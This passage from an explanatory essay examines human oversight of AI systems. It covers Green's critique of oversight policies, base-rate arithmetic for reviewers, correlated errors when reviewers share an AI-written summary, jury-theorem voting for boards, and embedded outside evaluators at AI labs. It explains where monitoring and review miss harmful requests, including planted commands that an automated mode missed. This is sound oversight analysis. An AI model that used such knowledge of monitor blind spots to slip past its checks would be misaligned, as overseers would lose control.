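Some of these signers know a great deal about AI (Anthropic's chief executive is a former AI researcher), but many board members don't. Executives make the decisions with advice from specialists, as at NASA. They answer for revenue and schedules as well as safety, so a lack of knowledge may not be the main danger.

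### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. It also argues that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because officials feel safe adopting them when they believe someone is checking, while vendors and agencies can avoid responsibility for the harm. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) reports that Green wrote in a co-authored op-ed that even "meaningful" human involvement shouldn't be treated as an antidote to AI harm.

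The first claim is true of many reviewers but too broad. The call workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. A rule that gave every overseer independent information would be much less open to Green's criticism than one that only requires a signature.

The claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it depends on what an agency would have done without a human reviewer. If it would have used the same algorithm unsupervised, the reviewer didn't legitimise the algorithm and may have prevented some harm, but if it would have rejected the algorithm, adding a reviewer made the harm possible. Article 22 gives organisations a motive to add a token reviewer, but that doesn't show how often they add one to keep a system they would otherwise have dropped.

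One reply to Green is that a signature makes somebody accountable. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation bias errors in a simulated flight task if they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability for other things didn't help, so having to sign might not make a nurse check more carefully if the nurse answers mainly for waiting times.

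However, the signer may take the blame for a failure that others caused. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a collision. After the fatal crash of Uber's test car in Arizona, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, which had delayed the car's emergency braking, but the safety operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) finds no settled rule on whether the clinician, the developer or the hospital is responsible when a clinician accepts a medical AI's wrong answer without enough scrutiny.

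Another reply is that people need someone to appeal to. A welfare recipient who knows a debt is wrong can explain why to an official, who then has information the algorithm lacked. This supports Article 22's right to contest a decision better than it supports routine approval, because the official looks only at cases where somebody has objected. The right to appeal doesn't help a patient who never finds out that a model rated their chest pain as minor.

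The third reply is that oversight fails because organisations design it badly. Faas and colleagues cite a theory by Sterz and colleagues that an effective overseer needs four things: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions (which fatigue can undermine) and the motivation to do the job properly. The cabinet committee that approved Robodebt had the power but lacked the knowledge, while a nurse with three minutes per patient may be too tired to use what they know.

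This reply is closer to Green's position than it looks. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before they can adopt one. A well-designed check would pass. The disagreement is mostly about what an agency may do before anyone has tested the check. Green's proposal would make the agency wait, whereas the AI Act will let it go ahead with a trained overseer.

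### What one reviewer adds

Suppose an AI system sends a reviewer 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. The reviewer stops 40% of the harmful requests and also refuses 5% of the sound ones by mistake. So four harmful requests are stopped and six get through, while about 50 of the 990 sound requests are refused. If *π* is the share of requests that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the reviewer stops and *f* the share of sound requests refused, the share of refusals that are right is

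*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*) = 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.0495) ≈ 7.5%

Only about one in 13 of the reviewer's refusals blocks a harmful request. The reviewer is eight times as likely to refuse a harmful request as a sound one, but sound requests are 99 times as common.

Approval doesn't add much information. The share of harmful requests falls from 1% before review to 0.63% among those approved. Someone who treats the signature as proof of safety is relying on a risk reduction of just over a third.

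The check wrongly refuses about 50 requests for every four harmful ones it stops, so it is worthwhile if a harmful request does more than about 12 times as much damage as a wrong refusal, leaving aside the reviewer's time. At a minute per request, the reviewer spends about four hours for each harmful request stopped. That is little time to spend preventing the loss of a company's database, but a lot to spend preventing a duplicate email.

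The reviewer's overall accuracy is 94.5%, but approving everything would be 99% accurate. Gitau describes the same problem in blood cancer, where the cells that matter for diagnosis may be as few as 1% of those on a slide, so a model can score well while missing them. Rewarding reviewers for accuracy, or for having few refusals overturned, would encourage them to approve everything.

Appeals work better because a larger share of the decisions reviewed are wrong. Suppose the 1,000 cases are loan decisions, 10 of them wrong, and that half of the people with a wrong decision appeal, along with 2% of the others. The reviewer gets about 25 cases, five of them wrong. At the same rates as before, 40% for wrong decisions and 5% for correct ones, the reviewer reverses two wrong decisions and about one correct one. This corrects half as many errors as reviewing every case, but the reviewer handles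 only a fortieth as many cases, and about two-thirds of the reversals are justified.

### Adding a second reviewer

If a second reviewer is just as good and makes independent errors, a harmful request has a 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 chance of getting past both, so on average 3.6 of the 10 get through instead of 6. But wrong refusals nearly double when either reviewer can refuse.

The benefit of a second reviewer mostly disappears if both reviewers read the same AI-written summary. Suppose the summary omits the sign of danger for half of the harmful requests, and each reviewer spots it 80% of the time when it is included. One reviewer then stops 40% of harmful requests, and two stop 0.5 × (1 − 0.2²) = 48%. Out of 10 harmful requests, the second reviewer prevents 0.8, instead of the 2.4 expected if the two reviewers' errors were independent. Adding more reviewers could never stop more than five of the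 10, because the summary omits the sign of danger for the rest.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests let through (of 10) | Sound requests refused (of 990) | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 6 | 50 | 7% |
| Two independent reviewers, either can refuse | 3.6 | 97 | 6% |
| Two reviewers with the same summary, either can refuse | 5.2 | 97 | 5% |
| Two independent reviewers, both must refuse | 8.4 | 2 | 39% |

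In practice, different reviewers' errors overlap. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's.

The AI Act requires a second reviewer only when a system identifies somebody remotely from their face or another physical feature. Article 14 forbids the deployer to act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate. Separate checks are the right idea, but both reviewers may make the same mistake. Face recognition systems err by picking someone who looks like the right person, and a resemblance that fools the first reviewer is likely to fool the second. One of them could instead check something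 other than the face, such as whether the person was in another city at the time.

### Boards, panels and the jury theorem

Larger groups can do much better than their members, or much worse. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed this in 1785. Suppose *n* people, an odd number, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

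Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* people are right. If *p* is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, it becomes less reliable.

| Chance that each person is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
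| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

A board of 11 fairly sensible people may still make bad decisions about AI, because a member can be right about most systems but miss most of the dangerous ones, as the reviewer in the model did. If 11 such people decide each request by majority vote, they stop only 25% of the harmful requests, fewer than any one of them would stop alone.

The table shows what the same 11 people would decide if objections from less than a majority were enough to refuse a request.

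| Objections needed to refuse | Harmful requests stopped (of 10) | Sound requests refused (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 10 | 427 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 15 |
| 6 (a majority) | 2.5 | 0 |

With a threshold of three, the group stops more than twice as many harmful requests as one reviewer and refuses less than a third as many sound ones. The group does better because it treats a few separate objections as a serious warning instead of outvoting them, although each member is no better at judging AI than before.

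All of this depends on board members judging independently, which they mostly don't. They read the same papers, hear each other's views before they vote and may defer to the chair. If the papers leave out the danger in half of the harmful cases, no voting rule can stop more than half of those cases except by refusing at random. A hospital board could get closer to the figures in the table by having members write down their objections before the discussion and sending one or two members to talk to the nurses who tested the model.

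Members of a citizen panel, who are usually chosen by lottery, should have more varied backgrounds than members of a board, so their errors may overlap less, provided the organisers don't rely on a single briefing. But on a technical question, each member could easily be right less than half the time. In Beck and colleagues' trial, 82% of online workers caught misspelt or invented figures, and 31% caught figures that broke the reporting rules. If errors were independent and everyone equally able, a majority vote of 11 such people would catch 99% of the first kind and only 9% of the second. A panel could therefore reliably notice that a triage model's advice is rude or confusing, yet almost always miss that its training data came from the wrong patients.

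### Giving the technical judgment to specialists

In some recent arrangements, outside specialists do the testing. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, the non-profit that measures AI time horizons, access similar to its own employees'. The company compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

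*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

These evaluators have far better access to the evidence than a board that reads the company's own summary, and their careers depend less on the product. But they can't stop a release. If METR found a serious danger, the company's executives would still decide how to respond, though publication would make the finding harder to ignore. The companies also agreed to the arrangements voluntarily. A bank can't choose its regulator or negotiate the scope of an inspection, so Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners somewhat overstates the evaluators' independence.

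Three proposals in the US Congress would add the missing power to block dangerous AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the news outlet Transformer, compares the three, none of which is law. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

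| Arrangement | Who examines the model | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | The company's own specialists | Chief executive or board |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside specialists whom the company has admitted | The company |
| Proposed US laws | Government evaluations | The company or the regulator |

Government evaluators would probably be more independent of the companies but could face pressure from politicians. A non-specialist might still make the final decision, since an agency head or minister can overrule the technical staff. Evaluating a new AI model also takes skilled people, and the companies can usually pay them more than governments can.

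When harmful requests are rare, most of a specialist's refusals can be wrong too. If a specialist stopped 80% of the harmful requests in the model, twice as many as the first reviewer, and still refused 5% of the sound ones, six refusals in seven would be wrong. A regulator that blocked AI models on that basis would face complaints that it was too cautious, and most of them would be justified even if the policy did more good than harm. Specialists can also share blind spots. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a danger that its methods can't detect might go unnoticed at both.

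The embedded arrangements are less than two months old, which is too new to show how much the evaluators catch. The company could test this by planting a hidden flaw in a model and seeing whether the evaluators find it. A hospital could run a smaller version of this test by paying an independent laboratory to try a triage model on the hospital's past patients, with some known errors mixed in.

### Deciding how much risk to accept

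Specialists can do the technical work, such as measuring how often a triage model under-triages patients, but they have no special authority to decide whether that rate is acceptable in exchange for shorter waits. That decision depends on values, and the people who bear the risk have a good claim to a say in it.

The two questions meet in the model's settings. A triage model estimates the probability *p* that a patient is an emergency, and someone has to choose the value above which it raises an alarm. If missing an emergency is *k* times as bad as treating a minor case as urgent, the alarm should go off when

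*p* × *k* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/(*k* + 1)

If a missed emergency is 10 times as bad as a false alarm (*k* = 10), the threshold is about 9%. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is about 2%, and the model will send many more people with minor problems to the front of the queue. Choosing *k* takes no knowledge of AI, so a panel of patients and staff could discuss it using examples. Engineers could then set the threshold and report how many errors of each kind to expect. If nobody at the hospital asks about *k*, the vendor will in effect have chosen it.

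The separation is never perfect, because values also affect what counts as a fact. Gitau points out that experienced specialists can disagree about whether a borderline cell is a plasma cell, the type they count to diagnose myeloma. A model with 94% accuracy has matched one set of expert labels 94% of the time, and other experts might have labelled the same slides differently. The hospital must also decide how much testing is enough, which depends on how bad it would be to approve a dangerous model or delay a useful one. Specialists can explain what another 1,000 test cases would reveal, but whether to wait for them is partly the board's decision.

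A sign-off form could keep the two kinds of judgment apart. Before anyone tests the model, the board would write down the highest under-triage rate it would accept. Specialists who don't work for the vendor would then estimate the rate as a range. The board would approve the model if the whole range is below the limit and refuse if the whole range is above it. If the range straddles the limit, the board would decide whether to pay for more tests. Fixing the limit first makes it harder to redefine a bad result as acceptable, as NASA's officials did with the eroded seals. The board could still change its mind, but it would have to do so on the record.

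Current rules mostly let the organisation that benefits from a system decide what risk is acceptable. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", and the provider usually makes that judgment first. At OpenAI, the chief executive accepts the remaining risk of a new model on behalf of everyone it might affect. Green proposes letting the public review and approve a government algorithm before an agency adopts it. This is also approval by non-specialists, but they would use the agency's evidence to decide whether to have the system at all, and nobody would expect them to catch its errors one by one.
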